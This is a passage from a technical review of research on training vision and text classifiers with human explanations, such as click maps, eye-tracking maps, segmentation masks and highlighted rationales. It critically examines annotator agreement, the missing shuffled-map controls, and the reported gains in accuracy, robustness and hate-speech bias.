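Suppose a picture has four regions to which the network gives importance 4, 2, 1 and 1, while people give them 1, 3, 0 and 0. Standardising both maps and setting negative values to zero gives (1.63, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1.63, 0, 0), which are 2.31 apart. If the network halves all its gradients, its standardised map and the distance don't change, so it cannot reduce this loss just by shrinking its gradients, as it can with HINT's loss.

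Fel and colleagues first compared 84 existing networks with ClickMe. They expressed each network's correlation with the average click map for an image as a percentage of 0.66, the correlation between the average maps from two halves of the players. DenseNet121, an older convolutional network, matched best, at 38%. The match declined among more accurate networks. ConvNext, the most accurate of the 84 at 85.8%, scored 22% on this measure, no better than a network with 63% accuracy.

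They also used the average of all click maps as a fixed prediction for every picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people's clicks better than this average map did. Scores in this range may therefore depend heavily on how closely a network matches people's bias toward the middle of the picture, and a fall from 38% to 22% need not mean that the networks match people less well on features such as faces or wheels.

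They then trained four networks with the harmonizer. The largest change was in a vision transformer, or ViT, a network that cuts the picture into patches and uses attention to combine information across all of them. Its match rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4 points. If players' errors are independent, 72.6% is a little over half of what a perfect predictor of the shared judgment could score. The full average would then have a reliability of about 0.80, so such a predictor could reach a correlation of 0.89, or 135% on this scale.

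Harmonizing changed how the network responded to the features people mark, as well as its gradient maps. Fel and colleagues tested whether 199 people and the networks could detect animals in pictures where only some of the features marked in Clicktionary were visible. As more features appeared, the harmonized ViT's accuracy rose more like people's than the original ViT's did, although the training had not included this task. But a different standard explanation method, which traces attention through the layers, showed almost no change. Its maps correlated with the click maps at 0.393 before harmonizing and 0.38 after.

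### What caused the gain in accuracy

Fel and colleagues report no run with random or shuffled maps, so their results do not show whether the four points depended on where people clicked. The training recipe could also be the cause, since it included several standard aids to generalisation, such as blending pairs of images, and the accuracy of vision transformers is sensitive to such choices. The researchers confirmed that two of the convolutional networks matched their published accuracy when trained by the same recipe without maps, but they describe no such check for the ViT, which gained the most. EfficientNetB0 also became much more human-like but gained very little accuracy.

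In later experiments from the same laboratory, reported in *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained 14 networks with the harmonizer, including several versions with different strengths of the map loss. In MaxViT Tiny, a tenfold increase in strength raised the match with people from 45.3% to 59.0%, but accuracy fell from 78.6% to 78.1%. In ConvNext Tiny, the same increase left the match at 73.2%, and accuracy fell from 75.9% to 75.4%. Both falls are small enough to be chance. Still, if matching people were what improved accuracy, one would expect the 14-point increase in match to have raised MaxViT's accuracy.

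Linsley and colleagues also trained four of the architectures without the map loss. This is the right comparison for the recipe, but their table of accuracies covers only the harmonized networks. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), from the same group, used the harmonizer on six networks and describes it as a partial solution that does not sacrifice performance, which is a more modest claim than a gain of four points. Neither follow-up is an independent reproduction.

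The 2023 experiments mainly tested adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. Successful attacks on harmonized networks changed the parts of the image that people click on, such as a monkey's face, while attacks on other networks often changed the background. This is close to what the training loss rewards, because the loss moves the network's gradients onto the clicked areas and the attacks follow those gradients. More interestingly, harmonized networks also needed larger changes before they failed. This is a real improvement in behaviour on altered images, but the experiments again had no shuffled control to show that it came from the content of the clicks.

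### Why more accurate networks match people less

Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the trade-off between accuracy and human-likeness, and consider them equally likely. Recent networks may exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, such as the background in which an object usually appears, or they may have become better than people at the task by using valid evidence that people ignore. For example, a network that identifies a dog from the texture of its coat would match click maps poorly because players painted the face, but the coat is valid evidence because it is part of the dog, whatever the background.

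Training on human maps should improve accuracy on unfamiliar data if the networks use shortcuts, but will limit it if they use evidence that people overlooked. As in the two-input example, accuracy on familiar data cannot show which explanation is right.

Both explanations also predict that a network forced to stop using this evidence should lose accuracy on ImageNet, but the harmonized networks did not. One reason may be that the trade-off is steepest for the most accurate networks, and the harmonized networks' accuracies, from 69% to 79%, were well below the best. A network that has learned less from its training data benefits more from extra guidance, or simply from an extra constraint. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the harmonizer on the largest models.

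Part of the trade-off may also reflect changes in network architecture. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues attacked 283 networks and measured how well the changed pixels matched the click maps. More accurate networks matched people less (a rank correlation of −0.53), and the most accurate one, at 89.57%, had a match of −0.15, so attacks on it mostly changed parts that people consider unimportant. But vision transformers as a group matched people much less than convolutional networks did, so a shift from convolutional networks to transformers would reduce human-likeness across the field even if accuracy had no effect. The explanation method also affects the measured match. The unharmonized ViT's attention maps matched people better than its gradients did, and the 84-network comparison used only gradients.

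A controlled experiment suggests that the training objective also matters. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of one network that differed only in how much weight they gave to naming an image's category versus modelling which images are likely to occur. The match with ClickMe was best when the modelling goal had a weight of about 0.3, and worse at either extreme. None of the versions trained on human maps, so a network can come to use more human-like evidence without people marking that evidence for it.

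On distorted images, the model's agreement with human errors peaked at a weight nearer 0.5 or 0.6, which was not the weight that made its evidence most like people's. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that a more human-like model can also reproduce human errors and biases, so they measure similarity to people but don't treat it as a guarantee of robustness.

### Training on free viewing

Clicks record what people think identifies an object, while eye movements during free viewing record what attracts people's attention when they have no task. In a further round of Clicktionary that used pictures from SALICON, the correlation between the two kinds of map was only 0.14.

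Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained a vision transformer on SALICON, whose mouse movements stand in for fixations, and ran the shuffled control that the click studies lacked. One copy of the network learned from the right map for each of 10,000 images, while another learned from maps that belonged to other images. Knights updated only the attention weights, about a third of the network, and used the loss

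L = L_distill + L_KL

L_KL measures the difference between the network's attention map and the human map. L_distill penalises any change in the final summary of the image that the network uses to choose a category.

Training on the right maps made attention more human-like than in either the original network or the shuffled control on all five of Knights' measures. Knights then tested for three known tendencies of human viewers. In the first two rows, a positive number means the first kind of object received more attention per unit of area. Lower entropy means more concentrated attention.

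| Tendency | People | Original network | Shuffled maps | Right maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate over inanimate | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Small over large objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |
| Entropy, in bits | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

The network acquired the human preferences only in part. For people and animals, training closed about a seventh of the gap between the network's preference and that of human viewers, and shuffled maps produced half of that change. For small objects, shuffled maps produced about two fifths of the change. Shuffling breaks the link between image and map but preserves what all the maps have in common, including the centre bias, and these shared features seem to account for much of the effect. Training concentrated the network's attention only slightly, from the equivalent of an even spread over 87% of the picture to 85%, compared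 with 65% for people.

Accuracy stayed the same on ImageNet, on images with added noise, blur or bad weather, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Knights presents this as a gain in human-likeness without a loss of accuracy, but the design made such a loss unlikely. L_distill held the final summary close to the original, and Knights froze the layer that turns this summary into a category, which left little room for the network's answers to get worse or better. The human maps gave no benefit even on ObjectNet, where better evidence ought to help.

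These preferences also probably would not help a classifier. Viewers with no task look at animals because animals are interesting. If a cat is lying on a couch and the label is "couch", a preference for the cat draws the classifier's attention away from the couch.

When Knights repeated the procedure with a ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Since the training did not make the model's attention more human-like, the drop in accuracy is evidence about the procedure and not about the maps. Knights suggests that a transformer has separate attention weights that can be adjusted without damaging what the network has learned, while a convolutional network does not. The ClickMe experiments partly support this, since applying click maps directly to the features of a ResNet-50 also made it match people less. But the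 harmonizer, which acts on gradients, made a ResNet-50 more human-like without reducing its accuracy, so the choice of loss function matters as well as the architecture.

### Outlines of whole objects

Instead of asking people which part of an object matters, one can mark the whole object. This avoids the preference for faces, because the body of the dog counts as evidence too. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, used segmentation masks, which mark every pixel that belongs to an object. If α is a network's average attention inside the mask and β its average attention outside, their loss is

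L = L_task + λ(β − α)

They tested six networks on breast ultrasound scans and on photographs of pets and flowers, with ten training runs for each combination. Attention improved greatly. On the pet photographs, for example, the overlap between a vision transformer's attention and the animal rose from 7.9% to 79.9%. The maps also became somewhat more faithful, since deleting their highest-ranked pixels lowered the networks' confidence faster than before.

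Accuracy improved much less, by an average of 3.1 points over training without masks across the 18 combinations of network and dataset. Most of the larger gains were on the ultrasound scans. The vision transformer that had learned to attend so closely to the pets classified them slightly worse, at 84.0% against 86.6%. Hundal and colleagues also trained networks to play a shooting game. Attention again improved clearly, but the gain in score was not statistically reliable.

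Hundal and colleagues' most revealing comparison used target regions from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. These regions were often fragmentary or in the wrong place, and the attention of networks trained on them overlapped with the object by only 2% to 13%. Yet these networks were only 1.1 points less accurate on average than those trained with the masks, which did better in only nine of the 18 combinations. This suggests that much of the gain in accuracy came from having some target for attention, even an incorrect one, although the CLIP regions are not random and so do not provide a full random-evidence control. Hundal and colleagues conclude that this kind of supervision may improve the quality of attention more than performance on the task.

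Machine-made maps can still work well against a known shortcut. In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) had a vision-language model mark the digit in each image and trained a small network to attend to it. On digits with a grey patch that gave away the answer, much like those of Ross and colleagues, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 96.2%. Ross and colleagues' method, which needs a person to mark the patch, reached 99.0%. The machine-made maps also depended on human knowledge, because the researchers had already identified the shortcut and told the vision-language model to treat a "corner patch" as background.

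Their other test shows a limit of marking regions. Each digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were reversed in the test. The ordinary network and Ross and colleagues' method both got 0.1% right. The colour and the shape occupy the same pixels, so a mark that covers the digit also covers the shortcut. Yang and colleagues reached 64.9% after reducing each mark to a thin band along the digit's edge, which favours shape. A click on a dog's face is ambiguous in the same way, because it records where the evidence is but not whether the player recognised the dog by the shape of its muzzle or the colour of its fur.

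## Highlighted words in reviews, fact-checking and inference tasks

A highlighted word is less ambiguous than a click on a dog's face because words are separate units with their own meanings. An annotator who marks "enchanting" in a film review identifies the feature as well as its location. Zaidan and colleagues used such highlights to train a film-review classifier in 2007.

The classifier gives each word in its vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. A positive total means a positive review. Let x stand for the words of a positive review, v for the words left after one highlighted passage is deleted, and w for the weights. Besides classifying x correctly, the classifier has to satisfy

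w·x − w·v ≥ μ(1 − ξ)

where μ is the margin by which the full review should score above the shortened one, and ξ ≥ 0 lets a highlight fall short at a cost. The classifier records only whether a word occurs, so any word that also occurs elsewhere in the review drops out of the difference. If someone highlights "the romance was enchanting", the requirement falls on "romance" and "enchanting", because "the" and "was" almost certainly appear elsewhere too. Highlighting a few words too many therefore does little harm.

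Missing highlights also did little harm. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points when half of the 1,600 training reviews had highlights, compared with 3.7 points when all of them did. Keeping a random half of the highlights in every review worked about as well as keeping all the highlights in half of the reviews.

All these highlights came from one of the researchers, who knew the correct label of each review and marked eight or nine passages on average. To measure agreement, two students and two of the researchers marked the same 100 reviews, each averaging between 5 and 11 highlights per review. The most thorough person's highlights overlapped with 80% of the least thorough person's, but the least thorough person's overlapped with only 40% of the most thorough person's, so these two seem to have differed mainly in how much they marked. The measure is lenient, however, because it counts a single shared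 word as an overlap and doesn't correct for chance. In four cases, one researcher cited a passage as praise and another cited part of it as a reason to call the review negative. One of these passages began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

Results from a single annotator might not generalise to others. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) replaced the deletion method with a statistical model of how a person chooses what to highlight, and reported significant accuracy gains for each annotator whose highlights they used.

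### Why agreement varies between datasets

The ERASER benchmark covers more tasks, and DeYoung and colleagues corrected for chance by measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa compares two sets of marks and, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Dataset and task | Average length in words | Kappa | Documents | What the marks were compared with |
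|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, fact-checking | 327 | 0.85 | 24 | Existing marks |
| e-SNLI, inference | 16 | 0.74 | 9,807 | Majority of three annotators |
| MultiRC, reading comprehension | 303 | 0.73 | 99 | Existing marks |
| Film reviews | 774 | 0.71 | 96 | Majority of two annotators |
| CoS-E, common-sense questions | 28 | 0.62 | 100 | Existing marks |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 3,583 | 0.62 | 199 | Majority of three annotators |

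One reason for the differences is the size of the unit people mark. In FEVER and MultiRC, people mark whole sentences, so two people who choose the same sentence agree on every word in it. People who mark individual words can agree on the evidence and still disagree about where it starts and ends. The tasks also differ, since a fact-checking claim often depends on one statement in the text, while a film review may contain a dozen equally good reasons for its label. Annotation rules can also create agreement. In e-SNLI, annotators decide whether a premise sentence supports a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. If the premise leaves the hypothesis open, the rules let them mark words only in the hypothesis.

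Comparing annotators with a majority vote inflates agreement, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. Suppose three people each mark a quarter of the words at random, about the share that people mark in e-SNLI. They agree with one another no more often than expected by chance, but each person's kappa with the majority is about 0.43. The published value of 0.74 is well above this, but it doesn't measure agreement between two annotators.

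With only two annotators, a word is in the majority set only if both marked it, so nearly all the words in that set will be among each person's marks. On the film reviews, the figure was 99%. Only 69% of the words a person marked were also in the majority set, and this figure is the better guide to how much the two people's marks overlapped.

### How the interface changes the marks

In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) had 332 people label the same ten film reviews and highlight their evidence, then compared the annotators with one another. The labels were nearly unanimous, but alpha for the highlights was only about 0.3. The different measure explains part of the gap between this and ERASER's 0.71. If two people each mark 12% of the words and agree with each other at 0.3, each will have a kappa of about 0.52 with their joint majority.

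In the first experiment, each participant saw one of six instructions. One was Zaidan and colleagues' request for the most important words and phrases, and another asked for all those that suggest the review is positive. Which instruction people saw made little difference, even to how much they marked. But all six asked for much the same thing, so the result doesn't show that people would mark the same words when asked what had influenced them as when asked what would convince a friend.

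The interface mattered more. When participants could drag the mouse across several words, the median participant marked 14.2% of the text. When they had to click each word separately, this fell to 5.7%, and also asking for "words" instead of "words and phrases" lowered it to 4.5%. Nine of the 18 people who could drag marked the whole phrase "worst movie I have seen". Only three did so when they had to click, and one when the instructions also asked for "words". Adjectives made up 17% of the marked words in the first group and 37% in the last. A model trained on the last group's marks would learn more about single adjectives and less about the phrases around them than one trained on the first group's, although the readers and reviews were of the same kind.

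Sullivan and colleagues' data also show how much of this disagreement averaging can remove. For two groups with different instructions, the average marks of three people from each group correlated at about 0.6. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.90 for 18 people from each, and the actual correlations were 0.91 to 0.95. Nearly all the disagreement between these groups was therefore random. Between people who could drag and people who could not, the correlation for three people was about 0.52, which predicts 0.87 for 18. The actual correlations were 0.84 and, for those asked only for words, 0.76. At least for those asked only for words, the interface seems to have shifted everyone's marks in the same direction, which adding annotators would not correct.

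Some participants also had to mark evidence for the label they had rejected. They marked another 3.5% to 4.8% of the text, with even lower agreement. In two of the three groups that did this, more than 70% of people marked the same word as evidence for both labels at least once. For instance, the phrase "not very interesting" counts against a film, but the word "interesting" alone counts in its favour. A loss that only rewards the model for relying on a marked word doesn't specify which label the word should support.

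Agreement can look much higher when annotators start from text that is already marked. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.84 for short film-review snippets, well above the 0.46 of HateXplain, a hate speech dataset that three people marked. But according to the paper's appendix, the two film-review annotators were checking highlights that a language model had produced. Both saw the same highlights, so alpha would have been 1 if both had accepted every mark without reading it. On a set of human-marked snippets, only 58% of the words that the model highlighted were also in the human marks, so it tended to mark too much. The alpha of 0.84 shows that two people corrected the model's suggestions in similar ways, but it is weak evidence that they would have chosen the same words unaided.

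### Predicting the label from the highlights

Even if people agree on what to highlight, the highlights may not contain enough information to determine the label. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied the sufficiency test to human highlights in six datasets, using four kinds of model, the strongest of which was the language model RoBERTa. The score is 1 minus any fall in the model's confidence, so the best possible score is 1.

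One of their examples is the claim about the album *No Way Out*, whose release date is in a sentence that calls the album only "it". The reader who marked the date already knew what "it" meant and didn't need to mark the album's title. Another person who reads the claim and the marked words will probably assume that "it" is the album. The model did not make this connection. With only the marked words as evidence, its confidence in its original answer fell by 0.995, for a sufficiency of 0.005. Removing the marked words lowered its confidence by only 0.224.

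Sufficiency scores can also be misleadingly high. Another of the datasets consists of Wikipedia comments in which annotators highlighted personal attacks. If a comment contains no attack, they highlight nothing, and the model receives an empty text. For one friendly comment, sufficiency was 0.971 because the model assumes that a comment is harmless unless something suggests otherwise. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing the score S with the score S₀ for an empty text:

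(S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

For the friendly comment, S and S₀ are the same, so the corrected score is zero.

Confidence and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Sufficiency was 0.85 for MultiRC, which means that confidence fell when the model saw only the marked sentences, yet its accuracy rose. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, give accuracy figures for three of the datasets, using a BERT model that had learned from full texts:

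| Dataset | Accuracy on the full text | Accuracy on the human rationale alone |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% |

Removing unmarked sentences in MultiRC also removes distractions, but removing unmarked words in e-SNLI leaves fragments of short sentences, unlike anything the model saw in training. When the researchers also trained the model on the marked words alone, its accuracy on e-SNLI rose to nearly 100%, but they think this is probably because the highlights reveal the label. If annotators may mark words only in the hypothesis when the premise neither supports nor contradicts it, a model can recognise those cases from where the marks are, without understanding either sentence. The marks in MultiRC can't reveal the label in this way, because people marked the evidence for a question and the same marks apply to its right and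 wrong answers.

On the long film reviews, the 2020 study found that accuracy was higher with the highlights than with the full text. This shows that the highlights contain a strong signal, but part of it may again come from the annotator's knowledge of the label. Someone who knows that a mixed review is positive marks the praise and leaves out the criticism, which makes the answer obvious. Zaidan and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, did poorly when trained on the highlights alone, because it then had to classify full reviews that nobody had marked.

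Human rationales did poorly in this test on SST, a set of short film-review snippets. Annotators had rated the sentiment of every word and phrase in these texts instead of highlighting evidence. Carton, Rathore and Tan turned the ratings into rationales by keeping each phrase whose sentiment was stronger than that of any of its parts. This rule keeps both strongly positive and strongly negative phrases, whatever the overall verdict, so it does not favour the correct label as a reader's highlights can.

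Carton, Rathore and Tan also deleted random parts of the rationales to see how quickly sufficiency fell. It fell slowly in the film reviews, SST snippets and personal attacks, because many marked words repeated the same evidence, and faster in the inference, fact-checking and reading-comprehension data. MultiRC rationales consist of two to four sentences that a reader has to combine, so losing one can make the others useless.

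### Missed words and extra words

In the later study, Carton, Kanoria and Tan used this difference to design better training. They first took a model trained on full texts and gave it MultiRC rationales with some marked words deleted or some unmarked words added. They could delete about 40% of the marked words before the model did worse than with the full text. Adding the same number of unmarked words reduced its performance much less. On FEVER and e-SNLI, the rationales helped only if they kept more than 90% of their words.

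Missed words are so costly here partly because of the type of model. It has two parts: one predicts which words a person would mark, and the other answers from those words, with the rest hidden. If the first part misses a necessary word, the second can't recover it, but an extra word is only a distraction. Carton and colleagues therefore changed the training loss to

L = L_task + (1/n) Σᵢ (1 + λαᵢ) ℓ(αᵢ, α̂ᵢ)

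where n is the number of words, αᵢ is 1 if a person marked word i and 0 otherwise, α̂ᵢ is the model's prediction of that mark, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. With λ = 4, missing a marked word costs five times as much as adding an unmarked one.

They also tried predicting marks for whole sentences, and replacing the hidden words with visible ones that carry a tag saying "unimportant". A fourth idea was to learn only from rationales that were sufficient for the model to predict the right label. They trained 72 combinations of these settings on MultiRC and on FEVER, and 36 on e-SNLI:

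| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on the full text | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Two-part model, no human marks | 67.2% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Two-part model, equal penalties | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Best combination | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

Ordinary training on human marks made the two-part model worse than BERT on two of the three datasets. The best combinations outperformed BERT on all three, though the gain on e-SNLI was not significant. In a regression across all the combinations, heavier penalties for missed words were associated with gains of 1.7 points on MultiRC and 0.7 on FEVER. Tagging words instead of hiding them helped on the same two datasets but lowered accuracy on e-SNLI by a point.

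Learning only from sufficient rationales made no reliable difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on FEVER and 3.2 on e-SNLI. Carton and colleagues suggest that this left the model with too few examples. It may also have removed useful ones, since the model can already use the rationales that pass the sufficiency test and still has something to learn from some that fail.

These gains are imperfect evidence for the value of human marks, because choosing the best of 72 models favours lucky ones, and Carton and colleagues do not report running the best combination with shuffled marks. MultiRC still offers the strongest support for rationales among these three datasets, since it gained the most and also had the most room to improve according to the test on rationales alone.

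Including the missing context doesn't always help, either. One FEVER claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. Pictures. The human marks leave out the statement that the company has belonged to the Wanda Group since 2016. The best model selected this statement but still judged the claim to be true, so correcting the human marks would not have fixed the error.

### Gains that appear only on other data

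The models in these experiments were tested on data like their training data. Joshi and colleagues compared 18 combinations of importance score and loss. None significantly improved accuracy on this kind of data for either sentiment or inference, but many did better on unfamiliar data.

For inference, they trained on e-SNLI highlights and tested on MNLI, a dataset with more varied kinds of text. Without highlights, the F1 score for predicting the label was 46.2. With highlights, it rose to between 52.4 and 55.3 for five of the six losses that used gradients and barely changed for the sixth. Methods that used attention weights gained less, reaching between 48.6 and 51.3.

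Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, in which people or programs edit an example to change its meaning and often its correct answer. A model passes only if it gets the original and all the edited versions right. On IMDb film reviews, one of the better methods raised the pass rate from 73.9% to 81.5%. On inference, the pass rate was between 14.9% and 17.5% with the methods that used gradients, compared with 16.8% without highlights. Most of these methods got more of the edited examples right, but they were no better at getting every version of an example right.

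The sentiment results may be weak evidence of which words readers choose to highlight. Joshi and colleagues cite the 2020 study for their SST data, so they probably used the rationales that Carton, Rathore and Tan derived from phrase ratings rather than from highlighting. That would help explain why ready-made sentiment word lists worked about as well, since both sources record which words are generally positive or negative.

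How many rationales a model needs is also unclear. Joshi and colleagues provided them for a random share of the training snippets:

| Share with rationales | SST snippets | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| 5% | 94.4% | 91.6% | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| 15% | 94.5% | 90.1% | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| 50% | 93.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
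| All | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |

Rationales for 5% of the snippets gave higher accuracy than rationales for 15% or 50% on all three unfamiliar datasets. Accuracy varied so much between training runs that the drop at 15% and 50% may be noise. Choosing snippets for which the model had no strongly important words gave 96.5% accuracy on the long reviews with only 5% marked, and this method also did worse at 15% and 50%. On template-based tests of particular language skills, the full set of rationales was the only amount that brought no improvement on any test.

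Their comparison of annotation time also has limits. They estimated that half an hour of highlighting (16 snippets) was about as useful as 24 hours of labelling (615 snippets). But on the IMDb contrast sets, the two were level only because neither had improved on the starting model, with pass rates of 72.2% and 71.6% against 71.8%. After 48 hours, labels alone raised the rate to 77.1% and labels with highlights to 78.7%, while highlights alone reached only 73.4%. So highlighting existing examples may be the better use of limited annotation time, but new labels become more useful as more time is available.

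The time estimates look strange, because online workers took an average of 141 seconds to label a snippet of about 19 words, while all four of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators labelled entire reviews in less time. Some workers were probably doing something else during that time. In the film-review experiment by Sullivan and colleagues, giving labels and highlights took about 2.5 times as long as giving labels alone, and marking evidence for both sides took 3.8 times as long.

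### Same label, different reasons

Highlights in inference data have a further problem because the evidence is often that something is missing. In an example from Carton, Kanoria and Tan, the premise is that a big dog catches a ball on its nose, and the hypothesis is that the dog is sitting down while trying to catch it. The premise doesn't mention whether the dog is sitting, so the hypothesis could be true or false. An annotator can highlight "sitting down" in the hypothesis, but the same highlight would be appropriate if the premise were that the dog was standing, which would make the label "contradiction". Their best model wrongly gave that label to the original example.

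Written explanations distinguish these cases better. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the explanations in two inference datasets into eight kinds of reasoning, such as relying on word meaning, background knowledge or the absence of a mention. One trained annotator did the sorting, and a second who repeated part of it agreed closely (kappa of 0.83 and 0.79). For each dataset, the researchers then compared four people who had worked on the same items.

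In one dataset, VariErr, the overlap between the four people's kinds of reasoning was 0.76 when all four gave the same label and 0.50 when they gave three different ones. In the other, LiveNLI, the figures were 0.62 and 0.54, so people who gave the same label were only slightly more likely to have reasoned alike. People can also reason alike but choose different labels. For example, two people may both notice that the premise doesn't mention something, and one will call it a contradiction while the other says it leaves the question open.

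Part of this variation comes from the annotators' habits. In LiveNLI, one person drew an inference from background knowledge in 54% of their explanations and another in only 16%, although they judged nearly the same sentences. Hong and colleagues analysed explanations rather than highlights, so these figures don't show how much the marked words would differ. They do show that annotators chosen because they give the same labels may still have different reasons. If one person does most of the marking, as in Zaidan and colleagues' experiments, a model may learn that person's habits along with the task.

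## Hate speech rationales and the question of who is asked

Pooling several people's highlights reduces the influence of any one person's habits. It also treats the differences between people as errors that average out, which is doubtful for hate speech. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a remark about immigrants is hateful or only rude, and neither has to be mistaken.

For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) used lists of words common in abusive posts to collect 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three online workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the majority decided. The researchers left out 919 posts on which all three chose different labels.

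When the majority labeled a post hate speech or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words that could justify that label, about five or six per post. Mathew and colleagues tried to have the original annotators do this but couldn't always. The highlights therefore record what people think would justify the majority's label, and someone who considered a post normal might have had to mark the evidence that it was hateful.

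Muscato and colleagues report an alpha of 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the rationales. (Mihaila compared the film-review highlights with a figure of 0.46, which is Mathew and colleagues' alpha for labels.) People probably agreed more about the evidence because the label was already fixed when they marked it. Screening the annotators may also have raised agreement. Mathew and colleagues kept 253 of the 621 people who took a pilot test, choosing those who classified posts accurately, which for disputed posts can only mean the way the researchers would classify them.

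Agreement was higher in *HateBRXplain* (Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto, 2025), a set of 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments marked by experts, with alphas of 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for rationales. This set also has two labels instead of three, and all its comments come from politicians' accounts, so the higher agreement may not be due to expertise alone. Two postgraduate students marked the 3,500 offensive comments. Out of about 15 words per comment, one marked 7.7 on average and the other 5.1. Their passages overlapped at 0.675, compared with 0.486 for random marks of the same length. Correcting for chance gives (0.675 − 0.486)/(1 − 0.486), or about 0.37, although this measure treats partial overlaps differently from alpha.

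These figures don't show whether people disagreed by mistake or because they saw the post differently. Researchers could find out by having the same people mark the same posts again some weeks later. If the people matched their own earlier marks much better than they matched other people's, the differences would reflect stable views or habits.

Some disagreements do look like differences of view. Muscato and colleagues give the example of a post that insults people who support immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech, and a third called it offensive. Only the third marked the word "idiot". That choice makes sense for someone who thinks the post is mainly an insult, but a majority vote removes the marking.

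### Merging three people's marks

In the invented sentence "Villagers are too lazy to fix a fence", one person might mark "lazy", another "villagers" and "lazy", and a third "villagers", "too" and "lazy". The majority rationale is then "villagers" and "lazy". The union, which keeps every word that anyone marked, adds "too". A soft rationale scores each word by the share of people who marked it, which gives 1 for "lazy", 0.67 for "villagers", 0.33 for "too" and 0 for the rest.

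Mathew and colleagues started from these proportions and turned them into weights that add up to one, so that a model's attention could be trained to match them. If r̄ᵢ is the share of people who marked word i, its weight is

tᵢ = exp(r̄ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(r̄ⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ, which the researchers tuned on validation data, strongly affects what the target means. The five words that nobody marked share 45% of the weight at τ = 1 but less than 3% at τ = 0.2. At τ = 0.2, "lazy" gets 79% and "villagers" only 15%, although they are just one vote apart. A soft target can therefore exaggerate small differences between annotators. In normal posts, every word gets the same weight.

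### What training on the rationales changed

Mathew and colleagues trained BERT and an older recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, each with and without this target. The table gives the results for explanations based on attention. The bias score measures how well a model separates toxic posts from normal ones when both mention the same community, such as women or Muslims. It combines the results for ten communities, giving more weight to those on which the model does worst.

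| Model | Accuracy | Overlap F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Bias score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 62.1% | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 | 0.653 |
| Recurrent network, rationales | 62.9% | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 | 0.691 |
| BERT | 69.0% | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 | 0.762 |
| BERT, rationales | 69.8% | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 | 0.807 |

Accuracy rose by 0.8 points in both networks, or about 15 more test posts classified correctly. The recurrent network's explanations became more plausible, but BERT's became less plausible, even though the training rewarded attention to the marked words. BERT's attention also became less faithful on both tests. But when BERT's predictions were explained with LIME, a method that alters the input and measures how the output changes, comprehensiveness rose from 0.436 to 0.500.

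The most promising result is the reduction in bias. A model that has learned to treat any mention of Muslims as a sign of hate will wrongly flag harmless posts about them, and rationales might teach it to look for other evidence. But on a separate measure of such false alarms, the recurrent network got worse with rationales (from 0.662 to 0.636), while BERT improved (from 0.709 to 0.745). Mathew and colleagues did not run a control that replaced the human rationales with random evidence.

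Later results give more reason for doubt. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on HateXplain's majority rationales, penalizing the squared difference between attention and the marks. As they raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 100, overlap F1 rose from 0.122 to 0.678. Accuracy moved between 67.4% and 70.0% with no clear trend, and the bias score was almost the same without rationales (0.717) as with them (0.716). In Mathew and colleagues' experiment, BERT without rationales had a bias score of 0.762. The gap between the two baselines is as large as the improvement they attributed to rationales, though differences in the data splits or code may account for some of it.

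The design of the penalty helps explain why plausibility rose so much while accuracy hardly changed. BERT has 144 attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. Eilertsen and colleagues applied the penalty to only one head and used that same head as the model's explanation. That head can learn to give more weight to the marked words while the others work much as before. Choosing a different head in the same layer made little difference.

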